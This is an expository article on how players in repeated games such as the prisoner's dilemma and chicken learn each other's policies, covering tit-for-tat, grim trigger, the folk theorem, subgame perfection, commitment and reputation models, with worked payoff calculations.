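# Learning an opponent's policy in repeated games: when beliefs make cooperation self-enforcing

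## Repeated games, threats and the problem a learner faces

In a repeated game, the same players face the same choice many times, and each can react to what the others did before. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on several people, uses such games to explain how self-interested players can cooperate without a contract or a court. Players who cheat can expect the others to punish them in later rounds. The standard analysis assumes that each player knows how the others would react to anything, but in practice a player usually has to learn this. One approach is to treat the other players like any unknown environment, hold several hypotheses about how they react, and choose the action that does best given those hypotheses.

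Economists have asked since the 1980s whether two such learners end up cooperating, and since about 2018 computer scientists have asked the same about artificial agents that learn by playing against one another. The answer depends largely on what the players can imagine about each other, as a small game shows.

### The prisoner's dilemma, once and many times

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without first seeing the other's choice. The matrix lists the row player's payoff, then the column player's. *Learning to Forgive* (Norman, 2006) uses the same numbers.

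| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Row defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns 3 instead of 2 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. A player always gains 1 by defecting, but two players who both reason this way earn 1 each when they could have earned 2 each. Mutual defection is therefore not Pareto-efficient, because another outcome would help at least one player without hurting the other.

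The prisoner's dilemma dates from early 1950, when Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation persuaded two colleagues to play a version of it a hundred times in a row. The colleagues did not defect in every round. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the mathematician John Nash commented on a draft of the results, and ten sentences of his comments contained much of the later theory. He distinguished games with a fixed number of rounds from games with no fixed end, and noted that in the second kind a threat of permanent defection can sustain cooperation.

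In a repeated game, a player needs a policy, which is a complete rule that gives the player's action after every possible history of play. Game theorists call this a repeated-game strategy. Two common policies are tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's previous action, and grim trigger, which cooperates until anyone defects and then defects for ever. There are too many possible policies for a learner to consider one by one. Over just five rounds, a player who reacts only to the other's past actions can face 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 different situations. With two options in each, there are 2³¹ policies, which is the "over two billion" that Rasmusen (2005) mentions in *Reputation and Repeated Games with Symmetric Information*.

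To compare policies, a player has to add up payoffs over time. The discount factor, δ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that a player gives to next round's payoff relative to this round's. A payoff of 2 in every round is then worth 2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2/(1 − δ), which is 20 when δ = 0.9. The expected undiscounted total is the same if the game continues after each round with probability δ, so δ = 0.9 also describes a game that lasts ten rounds on average.

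In either reading, no round is known in advance to be the last. This matters because if both players knew that round 100 was the last, both would defect in it, since there would be no later rounds for their choices to affect. Nothing they did in round 99 could then change what happened in round 100, so they would defect in round 99 too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

A best response is a policy that earns the most against the other player's policy, or against a given belief about that policy. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, each a best response to the others. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game. It is still an equilibrium when the game is repeated, because if one player always defects, the other can do no better than to defect too, but the repeated game also has many other equilibria.

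### Once the other's policy is fixed, only a decision problem remains

Once a learner has identified the other player's policy, choosing how to respond is a decision problem for one person. Jones and Zhang (2004) formalize this problem in *Rationality and bounded information in repeated games*. If the other player's action depends only on some summary of the past, such as the last round's outcome, the learner faces a Markov decision process, in which each action brings an immediate payoff and determines the probability of each possible next state. They also prove that the learner needs no longer memory than the opponent has. For example, if the opponent looks back one round, the learner has a best response that uses only the last round.

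The simplest hypothesis has no state. It assumes that the other player cooperates in each round with a fixed probability q, whatever has happened so far. Cooperating earns an expected 2q in the current round, and defecting earns 3q + (1 − q) = 1 + 2q. Defecting therefore earns 1 more at every q, and since the learner's action has no effect on later rounds under this hypothesis, defecting is best in every round. Even if a thousand rounds of observation pin q down to two decimal places, the best choice stays the same, because the hypothesis rules out the possibility that the other player responds to what the learner does.

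A learner playing against tit-for-tat can be in one of two states, depending on whether it cooperated or defected last round, because the other player is about to copy that move. Starting from the state where it cooperated, the learner has three plans worth comparing.

- Cooperating for ever earns 2/(1 − δ).
- Defecting for ever earns 3 once and 1 afterwards, or 3 + δ/(1 − δ).
- Alternating, with a defection followed by a round of penance, earns 3, 0, 3, 0 and so on, or 3/(1 − δ²).

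Multiplying the first two payoffs by (1 − δ) shows that cooperation does at least as well as permanent defection when 2 ≥ 3 − 2δ, or δ ≥ 1/2. Multiplying the first and third by (1 − δ²) shows that it does at least as well as alternation when 2(1 + δ) ≥ 3, which also gives δ ≥ 1/2. A player using grim trigger never cooperates again after one defection, so the learner's best response from then on is to defect too. Only the first comparison matters in that case, and the threshold is still δ ≥ 1/2.

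Tit-for-tat and grim trigger have equal thresholds, but a learner loses much more by defecting once against grim trigger. When δ = 0.9, steady cooperation is worth 20. A learner who defects once against tit-for-tat and then returns to cooperating earns 3, then 0, then 2 for ever, for a total of 19.2, a loss of 0.8. Against grim trigger, the learner earns 3 and then at most 1 per round for ever, for a total of 3 + 9 = 12, a loss of 8.

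Jones and Zhang worked out the best reply to each of the sixteen deterministic policies that look back one round. With the payoffs in the matrix, steady mutual cooperation is the best reply to only two of them, tit-for-tat and the one-round form of grim trigger. Against most of the others, the best reply is permanent defection, however patient the learner is. The rule "cooperate if both players did the same thing last time" narrowly fails to make cooperation the best reply. It punishes a defection with a single round of mutual defection and then returns to cooperation, so a learner who defects gains 1 now and loses δ next round. A learner who is even slightly impatient therefore does better by defecting.

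A learner's hypotheses are candidate descriptions of the other player's policy. A hypothesis is reactive if it says that the other player's future actions depend on what the learner does now. A learner without reactive hypotheses will always defect in the prisoner's dilemma. Reactive hypotheses can lead it to cooperate only if the reactions they predict reward cooperation heavily enough.

### Acting on a divided belief

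A learner at the start of a game is rarely sure of one policy. Let the learner give probability p to grim trigger and the remaining 1 − p to "always defect". Cooperating in the first round costs exactly 1 compared with defecting, whichever of the two the other player is using, because defection adds 1 in every column of the matrix. What the learner buys with that 1 is a chance at the future. If the other player is on grim trigger, each later round pays 2 instead of 1, and the stream of extra ones is worth δ/(1 − δ). If the other player always defects, the learner sees this at once, defects from round 2 on, and has lost nothing further. So the learner should cooperate when

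p × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1, that is, when p ≥ (1 − δ)/δ.

At δ = 0.9 the threshold is 1/9, so a learner is right to cooperate even if it thinks the other player is up to eight times as likely as not to always defect. At δ = 1/2 the threshold rises to 1, which agrees with the calculation for a known grim trigger.

Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, use this two-policy comparison to grade games by how risky cooperation is. They ask whether grim trigger is the better choice for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to use either policy. In the matrix above, grim trigger is at least as good as permanent defection for such a player once δ is at least 2/3. For discount factors from 1/2 up to 2/3, cooperation is therefore an equilibrium, yet this player should defect. They add that replacing grim trigger with tit-for-tat would not change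 the grades. That is correct if the learner must choose between tit-for-tat and permanent defection, but a learner who may pick any policy has a further option that changes the result.

The learner can defect in the first round and see what the opponent does. A tit-for-tat player opens with cooperation and a constant defector does not, so the first round reveals which one the learner is facing, whatever the learner plays. If the opponent plays tit-for-tat, the learner can restore mutual cooperation by cooperating in the second round. Compared with cooperating from the start, defecting first lowers the learner's payoff by 2δ − 1 against tit-for-tat and raises it by 1 against a constant defector. Opening with cooperation is therefore best only when p(2δ − 1) ≥ 1 − p, or p ≥ 1/(2δ).

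| Discount factor δ | Least belief in grim trigger that justifies opening with cooperation | Least belief in tit-for-tat that justifies it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.56 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.51 |

The right-hand column never falls below one half, however patient the learner becomes. As a result, two learners can end up defecting for ever, although either would have answered cooperation with cooperation. Suppose both have δ = 0.9 and divide their belief evenly between "always defect" and a cooperative policy. If the cooperative policy is grim trigger, both open with cooperation because the punishment for defecting could be harsh. Each then sees the other cooperate, rules out constant defection, and keeps cooperating. If it is the gentler tit-for-tat, both open with a defection as a test because they expect to lose little if it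 proves a mistake. Each sees the other defect in round 1, which no tit-for-tat player would do, concludes that the other is a constant defector, and defects from then on.

### The folk theorem

So far, one player's policy has been fixed and the other player has responded to it. The folk theorem describes what can happen when both players respond to each other. It is called a folk theorem because game theorists knew the result before anyone could claim credit for it.

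The theorem also depends on each player's minimax payoff, the lowest payoff to which the others can hold a player who replies as well as possible. In the prisoner's dilemma, the column player hurts the row player most by defecting, and the row player's best reply is to defect too, which yields 1. The game is symmetric, so the minimax payoff is 1 for each player. No equilibrium can give a player less than the minimax payoff on average, because the player could get at least that much by choosing a best reply in every round.

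The theorem states that if some pattern of actions gives each player an average payoff above the minimax payoff, then some Nash equilibrium of the repeated game yields those same payoffs, provided δ is close enough to 1. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, prove the basic version in a few lines. In their proof, every player follows the pattern that produces the desired payoffs for as long as everyone else does. If one player departs from it, the others hold that player to the minimax payoff for ever.

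To see that nobody wants to depart, write v for the payoff per round from the pattern, M for the most a player can grab in a single round, and m for the minimax payoff, and suppose that v arrives evenly. Staying is worth v per round. Departing is worth M once and at most m afterwards, which as a weighted average per round is (1 − δ)M + δm. Staying is at least as good when

δ ≥ (M − v)/(M − m).

The right-hand side is below 1 whenever v exceeds m, so a patient enough player does not deviate. For mutual cooperation in the matrix above, M = 3, v = 2 and m = 1, and the formula again gives 1/2.

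The equilibrium payoffs of a repeated prisoner's dilemma with patient players fill a region when plotted with one player's payoff on each axis. Its corners are (1, 1), where both always defect, (2, 2), where both always cooperate, and (1, 5/2) and (5/2, 1), where one player exploits the other in half of all rounds. The last two corners are limits that equilibria can approach arbitrarily closely.

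### Threats that a player would carry out

That proof does not show that a player would carry out the threat. Permanent punishment may hurt the punisher, so a player who has just suffered a defection may prefer to let it pass. This problem stays hidden in the Nash equilibrium because nobody defects and the punishment is never carried out, but cooperation still depends on what would happen if someone did defect.

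Collins gives an everyday example of this problem in *Strategic moves and commitment*. A customer threatens to complain if a company gives bad service. Complaining is a nuisance, so after bad service the customer gets −1 by complaining and 1 by not complaining. The company gets 2 from bad service and 1 from good service. It can see that the customer won't complain, so it gives bad service despite the threat.

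Subgame perfection is the stricter standard that rules out such threats. Two policies form a subgame-perfect equilibrium if they are best responses to each other after every possible history, including those the policies would never produce. Grim trigger meets this standard when δ ≥ 1/2. Once somebody has defected, both players defect for ever, and each is best responding to the other, since a lone cooperator gets 0. The economist James Friedman showed more generally that, if the players are patient enough, the threat of returning to an equilibrium of the one-shot game can sustain any outcome that all players prefer to that equilibrium.

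Tit-for-tat does worse, despite its good reputation. Suppose the row player defects once by accident and both players then stick to tit-for-tat. The column player retaliates while the row player returns to cooperating, and they then take turns defecting forever. Retaliating earns the column player 3, 0, 3, 0 and so on, worth 3/(1 − δ²), while overlooking the defection earns a steady 2. Retaliating is at least as good only if δ ≤ 1/2, but sustaining cooperation requires δ ≥ 1/2. Tit-for-tat against itself is therefore subgame-perfect only at δ = 1/2, a case that also appears in Jones and Zhang's list of equilibria. At any higher value it is still a Nash equilibrium, but a rational player would not carry out the punishment.

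Players who lose by punishing an offender need an incentive to do it. Fudenberg and Maskin show that, under discounting, it can fail to work to punish anyone who doesn't punish, then anyone who doesn't carry out that second punishment, and so on. In one of their games, the punisher loses 2 in every round of punishment while holding the offender to 0. The punishment for failing to punish must then be longer than the original punishment, and the next one longer still. Much of a long punishment falls far in the future, where discounting gives it little weight, so each further level requires a higher discount factor δ. The required values approach 1, and no δ below 1 satisfies them all.

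Fudenberg and Maskin's repair for two players is to have both punish each other for a fixed number of rounds after any defection, then return to the original pattern. If either player departs from the punishment, it restarts. Complying ends it soonest, so both players comply. In the prisoner's dilemma, this means mutual defection followed by a return to cooperation. The one-time gain from cheating is 1, and each round of punishment loses the cheater 1, discounted. One round is never quite enough, as above. Two rounds are enough when δ + δ² ≥ 1, which requires δ of at least about 0.62, and three are enough when δ is at least about 0.54. With this construction, Fudenberg and Maskin proved that the folk theorem holds in full for subgame-perfect equilibria in two-player games. Requiring threats to be credible therefore rules out some policies but doesn't reduce the range of payoffs possible for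 patient players.

### Permission without a choice

That range includes outcomes few people would call cooperation between equals. Suppose the players repeat a three-round cycle in which both cooperate for two rounds, then the column player defects while the row player cooperates. The row player receives 2 + 2 + 0 over a cycle and the column player receives 2 + 2 + 3, so their average payoffs per round are 4/3 and 7/3. Both averages exceed the minimax payoff of 1. Suppose also that either player would respond to any departure from the cycle by defecting permanently.

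The row player will keep to the cycle if δ is at least about 0.83. The temptation to defect is greatest in the round just before the exploitation. Keeping to the cycle from there yields 2, 0, 2 and then the same again, worth (2 + 2δ²)/(1 − δ³). Defecting yields 3 and then 1 for ever, worth 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Keeping to the cycle is at least as good when 2δ³ + δ² − δ − 1 ≥ 0, which gives the threshold of 0.83. The first cooperative round requires a δ of about 0.74, and the exploitation round only 0.62, because defecting then gains the row player just 1 and two good rounds are coming. The column player, who gains from the cycle, will keep to it at much lower values of δ.

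So at δ = 0.9, equal cooperation, the lopsided cycle and permanent defection are all subgame-perfect equilibria. Efficiency does not settle the choice, because the lopsided cycle is also Pareto-efficient: any change that helps the row player makes the column player worse off. Norman calls the result an "embarrassment of riches". Economists who apply the theory usually pick an efficient and symmetric equilibrium, but according to a standard textbook that Norman quotes, this practice has no accepted theoretical justification.

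Rasmusen (1992), in *Folk Theorems for the Observable Implications of Repeated Games*, proved that if players are patient enough, any sequence of actions over any finite number of rounds can be the opening of some subgame-perfect equilibrium of a game like this one. In his example, both players defect in the first round, exactly one cooperates in each of the next four, with the cooperator changing irregularly, and both cooperate from then on. Any deviation from this sequence leads to permanent defection. A learner who knows only that the other player is rational and patient can therefore infer almost nothing about round six from rounds one to five, and has to rely on prior beliefs to predict it.

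Equilibrium theory does little to explain where those beliefs come from. It assumes that each player already knows the other's policy, or behaves as if they did. Jones and Zhang see this as a shortcoming, since a simple program that happens to "know" its opponent in advance will beat a sophisticated one that has to learn. Similarly, they note that tit-for-tat draws cooperation only from opponents that can work out how their own actions affect its later moves.

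Under a weaker notion that fits learners better, cooperation is self-enforcing when each player finds it optimal given beliefs that the resulting play never contradicts. These beliefs need not be entirely true. If one player uses tit-for-tat and the other mistakes it for grim trigger, both will cooperate forever at δ = 0.9. The second player will never discover the mistake, because the two policies differ only in how they treat a player who has defected. Game theorists call situations that never arise in actual play "off the path", and players never test their beliefs about them.

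The same gap can preserve a harmful belief. Rasmusen points out, in the 2005 chapter, that if one player always defects, one best response is to defect until that player has cooperated ten times, and then to cooperate forever. The second player loses nothing by this, since the ten cooperations never happen. But suppose the first player, with δ = 0.9, believes that the second will always defect. Cooperating for ten rounds while the second player defects would lower the first player's discounted payoff by about 6.5, and exploiting the second player's permanent cooperation afterwards would raise it by about 7.0. The first player misses this small net gain because mutual defection gives no evidence of it, so learning from play need not lead to a good equilibrium.

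### Commitment and the game of chicken

The discussion so far has treated the other player's policy as something to learn. A player may also try to influence that policy, and the stakes of doing so are clearer in the game of chicken than in the prisoner's dilemma. In chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight.

| | Column swerves | Column goes straight |
|---|---|---|
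| **Row swerves** | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| **Row goes straight** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

Neither action dominates. If the other driver goes straight, it is better to swerve (a payoff of 1 instead of 0), and if the other driver swerves, it is better to go straight (3 instead of 2). The game has two pure-strategy equilibria, in each of which one driver goes straight and the other swerves. Each driver prefers the equilibrium in which the other swerves.

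If the row player tears out the steering wheel and throws it out the window in full view, the column player knows the car will go straight, and swerves. The row player gets 3 because it can no longer swerve. According to Collins, this works only if the other player can see the commitment and the commitment is irreversible. A driver who throws away the wheel unseen gains nothing and can no longer swerve to avoid a crash.

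The commitment payoff, also called the Stackelberg payoff, is what a player could earn by visibly committing to one course of action and letting the other player reply. *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1989) uses "Stackelberg strategy" for the fixed strategy to which a long-lived player would most like to commit. *Reputation* (Manea, 2016) computes the payoff by taking each action in turn, finding the other player's best reply (the one least favourable to the committing player, if several tie), and picking the action with the highest resulting payoff. In chicken, committing to go straight yields 3 and committing to swerve yields 1, so the commitment payoff is 3.

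*The Strategy of Conflict*, by the economist Thomas Schelling (1980; first published in 1960), is the classic treatment of these manoeuvres. It distinguishes a commitment, which fixes a course of action and has the effect of moving first, from a threat, in which one player announces a response to the other's move. Schelling calls a threat "a commitment to a strategy for second move". Threats are hard to make believable because the threatener would rather not carry them out if the occasion arose. In Schelling's example, a person threatens to blow up everyone in the room unless somebody closes the window. Nobody will believe the threat unless the speaker has somehow given up the freedom to back down.

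The value of commitment in the prisoner's dilemma depends on whether a player can commit to a reaction or only to one action repeated in every round. Committing to a single action gains the player nothing. If they commit to cooperating, the opponent defects and they get 0. If they commit to defecting, the opponent also defects and they get 1, which they could have had anyway. Committing to a reaction can give them much more. If they commit to grim trigger, any opponent with δ above 1/2 will cooperate, and they get 2. If they commit to the lopsided cycle, with permanent defection as the penalty for refusing, they average 7/3 against an opponent with δ above 0.83. They can push their average towards 5/2 against a very patient opponent by exploiting them in a little under half of the rounds. That opponent gets barely more than mutual defection would give, but still does best to go along if they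 read the policy correctly.

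## How a small doubt about the other player sustains cooperation (1982–2003)

Few players can bind themselves to a strategy as visibly as a driver who throws away the steering wheel in a game of chicken, but it can be enough for the other player to suspect that they are bound. Economists began to work out the consequences in 1982, starting with a repeated prisoner's dilemma whose length both players know, where cooperation seems hardest to sustain.

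### A known last round

Backward induction carries defection from a known last round back to round 1. Milchtaich and Weiss (2002), in *Acquired Cooperation in Finite-Horizon Games*, point out that this result holds even without the argument's apparent assumption that players would act rationally after histories that should never occur. If any Nash equilibrium had a last round in which some player might cooperate, that player could gain 1 by defecting in that round instead. The player would lose nothing later, because everyone was going to defect in all later rounds anyway and the other player has no worse punishment available. So there can be no last cooperative round, and therefore no cooperative round.

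Real players often cooperate for a while in such games, and earn more than the theory predicts. Following the theory can also seem unreasonable. *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games* (Wolitzky, 2024) discusses a chain store that faces a thousand possible competitors in turn. Fighting a competitor who enters costs the store money, so by backward induction it never fights and every competitor enters. But suppose the store has fought the first hundred. The theory still implies that the next competitor should enter, even though that competitor has seen the prediction fail a hundred times and has little reason to trust it.

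### Imitating tit-for-tat

*Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) resolved the puzzle by making one player slightly unsure about the other. The row player is selfish, but the column player believes there is a small probability p that the row player can only play tit-for-tat. Both players add up their payoffs without discounting. Measured relative to mutual defection, a round of mutual cooperation is worth 1 to each player, while a lone defector gains 2 and a lone cooperator loses 1.

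The argument compares what the selfish row player gains by cheating with what it gains by keeping the doubt alive.

1. Once it is common knowledge that the row player is selfish (both know it, both know that both know it, and so on), backward induction applies. Both defect to the end, and the rest of the game is worth 0.
2. Any departure from tit-for-tat reveals that the row player is selfish. A selfish row player therefore answers a defection with a defection, since forgiving it would lose a point and give the secret away.
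3. With n rounds left, the column player can cooperate until the row player first defects, and defect from then on. This earns n against a true tit-for-tat player and loses at most 1 against a selfish one, so it is worth at least pn − 1. A column player who has just defected must first sit through one retaliation, and can still expect at least p(n − 1) − 2.
4. A row player who follows tit-for-tat always finishes within 3 points of the column player. The selfish row player can therefore count on at least p(n − 1) − 5.
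5. Suppose the column player has just cooperated. If the row player defects, it gets at most 2 now and nothing later. If it cooperates, it loses at most 1 now and can expect at least p(n − 2) − 5 later. Cooperating is better when p(n − 2) − 6 > 2, or n > 8/p + 2.

With p = 0.01, the threshold is 802 rounds. In a longer game, the selfish row player follows tit-for-tat until 802 rounds remain. Both kinds of row player behave identically until then, so the column player's belief stays at 0.01. The column player still has a reason to cooperate, because a selfish player imitating tit-for-tat punishes defection just as a real tit-for-tat player would.

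Kreps and colleagues proved that the number of rounds in which anyone defects has an upper limit that depends on p but not on the length of the game. They also showed that if no other equilibrium would improve on the one being played, nobody defects until roughly the last 800 rounds. In a game of 10,000 rounds, the players then cooperate for at least the first 92%.

Cooperation still breaks down near the end. Suppose two rounds are left and a selfish row player is about to defect in both. If the column player cooperates once more before defecting in the last round, it gains 1 against a true tit-for-tat player and loses 1 against a selfish one, compared with defecting in both rounds. It should cooperate only if it believes the row player is at least 1/2 likely to be playing tit-for-tat, and a doubt of 0.01 is far too small.

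The limit of 802 rounds is crude. Even at p = 1, the formula allows defection in the last ten rounds, although a player certain of facing tit-for-tat would defect only in the last one. Conlon (2003), in *Hope springs eternal*, showed that much shorter games are enough. In earlier results, the required number of rounds grows in proportion to 1/p, but in Conlon's it grows only with the logarithm of 1/p. If p falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, 1/p becomes a hundred times larger, while its logarithm only doubles.

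### Which doubts work

The doubt can be about what the other player knows. Suppose the column player knows that the row player is selfish, but the row player isn't sure that the column player knows this. Kreps and colleagues found that the row player then plays tit-for-tat, hoping to deceive the column player, who pretends to be deceived because that gives a higher payoff. Cooperation lasts as long as the row player's selfishness is not common knowledge, even if both players know about it.

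A doubt about the game's length can also sustain cooperation. Milchtaich and Weiss describe a construction by the game theorist Abraham Neyman in which the game almost certainly lasts a fixed number of rounds, but the players lack common knowledge of that number. The players can then cooperate in nearly every round in equilibrium. The construction works only if there is some chance, however small, that the game goes on for an arbitrarily long time.

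Doubts about the other player's preferences support cooperation less reliably. Suppose each player thinks there is a small probability that the other prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting a cooperator. In some equilibria the players then cooperate for a long time, but in others they do not. If only one player has this doubt, both defect throughout.

The 1982 result depends heavily on tit-for-tat, because a small doubt sustains cooperation only if the player who holds it imagines the right kind of opponent. Aumann and Sorin (1989), in *Cooperation and Bounded Recall*, complained that "tit-for-tat is the input to the theorem as well as the output". Fudenberg and Maskin had already shown in 1986 that a small doubt involving a different policy can support almost any payoffs above the minimax level if the game is long enough. That policy follows some other pattern of play and defects forever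 after any deviation, and selfish players can imitate it.

### At most six surprises

Levine and Fudenberg found a setting in which the details of the doubt matter much less. One long-lived player meets a series of opponents who have seen all earlier rounds. Each opponent plays only once, so it chooses the best reply to what it expects in that round.

In a repeated game of chicken, one driver meets a new opponent every round. An opponent who thinks the driver will go straight with probability x expects 2 − x from swerving and 3 − 3x from going straight, so the opponent swerves when x is above 1/2. If everyone knows the driver's payoffs, a patient driver's average payoff in equilibrium can be anything from 1 to 3. Suppose instead that the opponents assign a prior probability of 0.01 to the driver being committed to going straight in every round. The driver is actually free to choose, but goes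 straight every time.

After each round, Bayes' rule divides the probability of commitment by x, the probability that the opponent had given to "straight". An opponent fails to swerve only if x is at most 1/2, so each failure at least doubles the probability of commitment, and no other round lowers it. Six failures raise it from 0.01 to at least 0.64, and a seventh would take it above 1, so at most six opponents can fail to swerve. Manea derives a general formula for this limit, the logarithm of the prior divided by the logarithm of the threshold belief, which here is ln 0.01/ln 0.5 ≈ 6.6.

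In the worst case, the six crashes come first and give the driver 0 each, and every later round gives the commitment payoff of 3. The discounted average per round is then 3δ⁶. The driver can get at least this much by always going straight, so no Nash equilibrium can give it less.

| Prior probability of commitment | Most surprises | Guaranteed average, δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.99 | δ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
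| 0.1 | 3 | 2.19 | 2.91 | 2.99 |
| 0.01 | 6 | 1.59 | 2.82 | 2.98 |
| 0.001 | 9 | 1.16 | 2.74 | 2.97 |
| 0.000001 | 19 | 0.41 | 2.48 | 2.94 |

A patient driver loses little even if the prior probability is one in a million. An impatient driver may gain nothing from the guarantee, because always swerving already earns at least 1. The argument also requires the driver to stay in the game until the surprises end, a condition that *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) examines.

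The prior may include many other committed policies, as long as "always straight" is among them. The opponents can also swerve without concluding that the driver is committed. If they expect even an uncommitted driver to go straight, x is close to 1, and seeing the driver go straight hardly changes their belief about commitment. They swerve because they expect the driver to go straight, even though they still think commitment is only about 1% likely.

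Going straight in chicken is closer to bullying than to cooperation, but the same arithmetic can support good behavior. In an example from *Reputations in Repeated Games* (Mailath and Samuelson, 2013), a firm chooses high or low effort while each customer chooses a customized or a standard product. The firm has the payoffs of the row player in the prisoner's dilemma, so low effort always gives it a higher payoff in the current round. A customer prefers the customized product if the probability of high effort is more than 1/2. If customers start with a prior of 0.01 that the firm always works hard, at most six of them can choose the standard product when it does. At δ = 0.99 the firm is therefore sure of an average payoff of at least 1.88, whereas it could be stuck at 1 if customers had no doubt about its type. The result doesn't help in the prisoner's dilemma itself, because an opponent who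 plays only once defects whatever it expects.

### Two patient players

Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma requires an opponent who cares about future rounds, and therefore about how the other player will behave in them. Suppose the firm has a single long-lived customer, who may suspect that the firm will work hard only until it sees a customized order and then stop for good. No amount of hard work beforehand can disprove this, because the suspicion concerns a situation that has not yet arisen. Wolitzky gives this as the reason Fudenberg and Levine's theorem fails against a patient opponent, even if the player building the reputation is far more patient.

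This problem doesn't arise in Chicken, because a driver who goes straight already holds the opponent to its minimax payoff of 1, so the opponent has nothing worse to fear after swerving. In other games, noise can help. If players sometimes misread each other's actions, these mistakes trigger the rewards and punishments in a policy, and the opponent gradually learns the parts it would otherwise never see.

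Equal patience creates a further difficulty, because greater patience makes one player willing to spend more rounds proving itself but also makes the other demand more proof before taking a risk. In *Reputation and Perfection in Repeated Common Interest Games*, Thomas and Cripps (1997) studied a game in which both players get 1 if both choose A, and 0 otherwise. One player may be committed to A, and neither has any reason to want a different outcome. Yet when both are very patient and commitment is very unlikely, the player who may be committed gets close to 0 in some equilibria.

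When two long-lived players both try to build reputations, their aims may also clash. In chicken, for example, two such drivers cannot both get a payoff of 3. Wolitzky guesses that games of this kind lead to a war of attrition, in which both players hold out until one gives in. In chicken, both drivers get 0 in each round that they both hold out.

### Common interests and short memories

Aumann and Sorin looked for conditions under which two long-lived players must cooperate. They studied games with common interests, in which one pair of payoffs is better for both players than every other pair. For example, both players might get 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and 0 if they choose differently. Both players always choosing B is an equilibrium, no matter how many times they repeat the game.

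In Aumann and Sorin's model, each player believes there is a small chance that the other is an automaton whose action depends only on its opponent's last few moves. The possible automata must include, for each action, one that always plays it, but the prior need not favor cooperative automata. If the doubt is small and the game is long enough or the players are patient enough, equilibria without randomization exist, and both players' payoffs are close to 2 in all of them.

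Suppose the players were stuck at B. The row player could start choosing A every time. The column player would notice that this was not the policy it expected, conclude that it faced an automaton, and experiment to find out which one. Once it learned that the automaton always chose A, it would choose A too. The row player would then get nearly 2 per round, so staying at B could not have been its best response.

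Players lose little by experimenting because the automaton soon forgets what they did. In one of Aumann and Sorin's counterexamples, an automaton with a long memory chooses the efficient action until the other player responds in kind, and then punishes forever. A player who assigns this automaton enough probability is afraid to respond in kind, so both players get 2 per round instead of 3. The long-lived customer had the same fear about the firm. The theorem also fails if the players may randomize. In the game where players get nothing unless both choose A, the randomized equilibria cover every average payoff from 0 to 1.

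The theorem does not cover the prisoner's dilemma, where each player's favorite outcome is to exploit the other. An older, narrower result covers that game. In 1978 Aumann and Mordecai Kurz, with help from Jonathan Cave, considered players who remember only the opponent's last move, which leaves eight policies each. They repeatedly eliminated any policy that never did better than some alternative and sometimes did worse. Only tit-for-tat survived for both players, though they had no theory at the time to explain why.

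### How fast experience wears a reputation down

A selfish player who imitates a committed one depends on the other player's uncertainty, which experience might remove, even within one relationship. Wolitzky describes a long-lived player whose short-lived opponents see only noisy signals of its actions. Once the player has a strong reputation, it can cheat occasionally without damaging that reputation much. In the very long run, though, the repeated cheating reveals to the opponents that the player is not committed. The payoff guarantee still holds, because a discounted average depends mostly on the early rounds.

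Jackson and Kalai (1997), in *False Reputation in a Society of Players*, asked what happens when successive groups play the same finite game and each can study how all earlier groups played. Suppose everyone is selfish. Later players learn that people defect in the last round, so they start defecting in the second-to-last, and their successors defect earlier still. But once everyone defects, a player who opens with cooperation stands out, and others may take that player for a tit-for-tat player. Cooperation might then return, perhaps in cycles.

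Jackson and Kalai proved that, as people learn from past play of the prisoner's dilemma, the probability that a group defects in every round approaches 1. Their theorem assumes that people initially give some probability to everyone, now and later, having nearly standard selfish payoffs. It does not apply if people are instead sure that every newcomer has a fixed, independent chance of being a tit-for-tat player, because they then can't learn anything about their next partner from past play.

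Conlon accepted that the learning happens and calculated how long it takes. In Conlon's model the world is either good, in which case each player has a small probability p of being committed to grim trigger, or bad, in which case nobody is. If the world is bad, belief that it is good falls on average by order p² log(1/p) per generation. In a representative 19-round game, this belief drops by one percentage point in a thousand generations.

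Learning is slow because selfish players behave like committed ones for most of the game, and committed players would be rare even in the good world, so the two worlds produce nearly the same record of play. By Conlon's formula, lowering p from 0.1 to 0.01 slows the learning about fiftyfold. If committed players don't exist, the hope of meeting one may therefore last longer when p is lower, though rarer committed players support less cooperation if they do exist. Laboratory players seem to learn faster than this. Embrey, Frechette and Yuksel (2017) found that people in games of known length first learn to cooperate conditionally and then, with experience, start defecting earlier in the game.

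## Bayesian players learn to predict each other (1993 onward)

Reputation models assume that the players are already in equilibrium. The column player may doubt that the row player is selfish, but it knows exactly how a selfish row player would behave. In *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, Kalai and Lehrer (1993) dropped this assumption. Their players start with private, possibly conflicting beliefs about each other's policies and learn only from play.

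### What the players know and what they learn

In the model, two or more players repeat a game forever and see every action. Each player knows its own payoffs but may know nothing about anyone else's. It holds a prior over the others' policies, updates it by Bayes' rule, and follows a policy that maximizes its expected discounted payoff. That payoff includes later gains from what the player learns now, so it experiments only when it expects those gains to make up for the payoff it gives up by experimenting.

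The theorem also requires each player's prior to contain a grain of truth. In the two-player version, which Kalai and Lehrer state in their 1990 working paper of the same title, this means that each prior gives positive probability to the policy the other player really uses, though that probability can be one in a million. Under this condition, the players eventually predict the future of the game accurately and play a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

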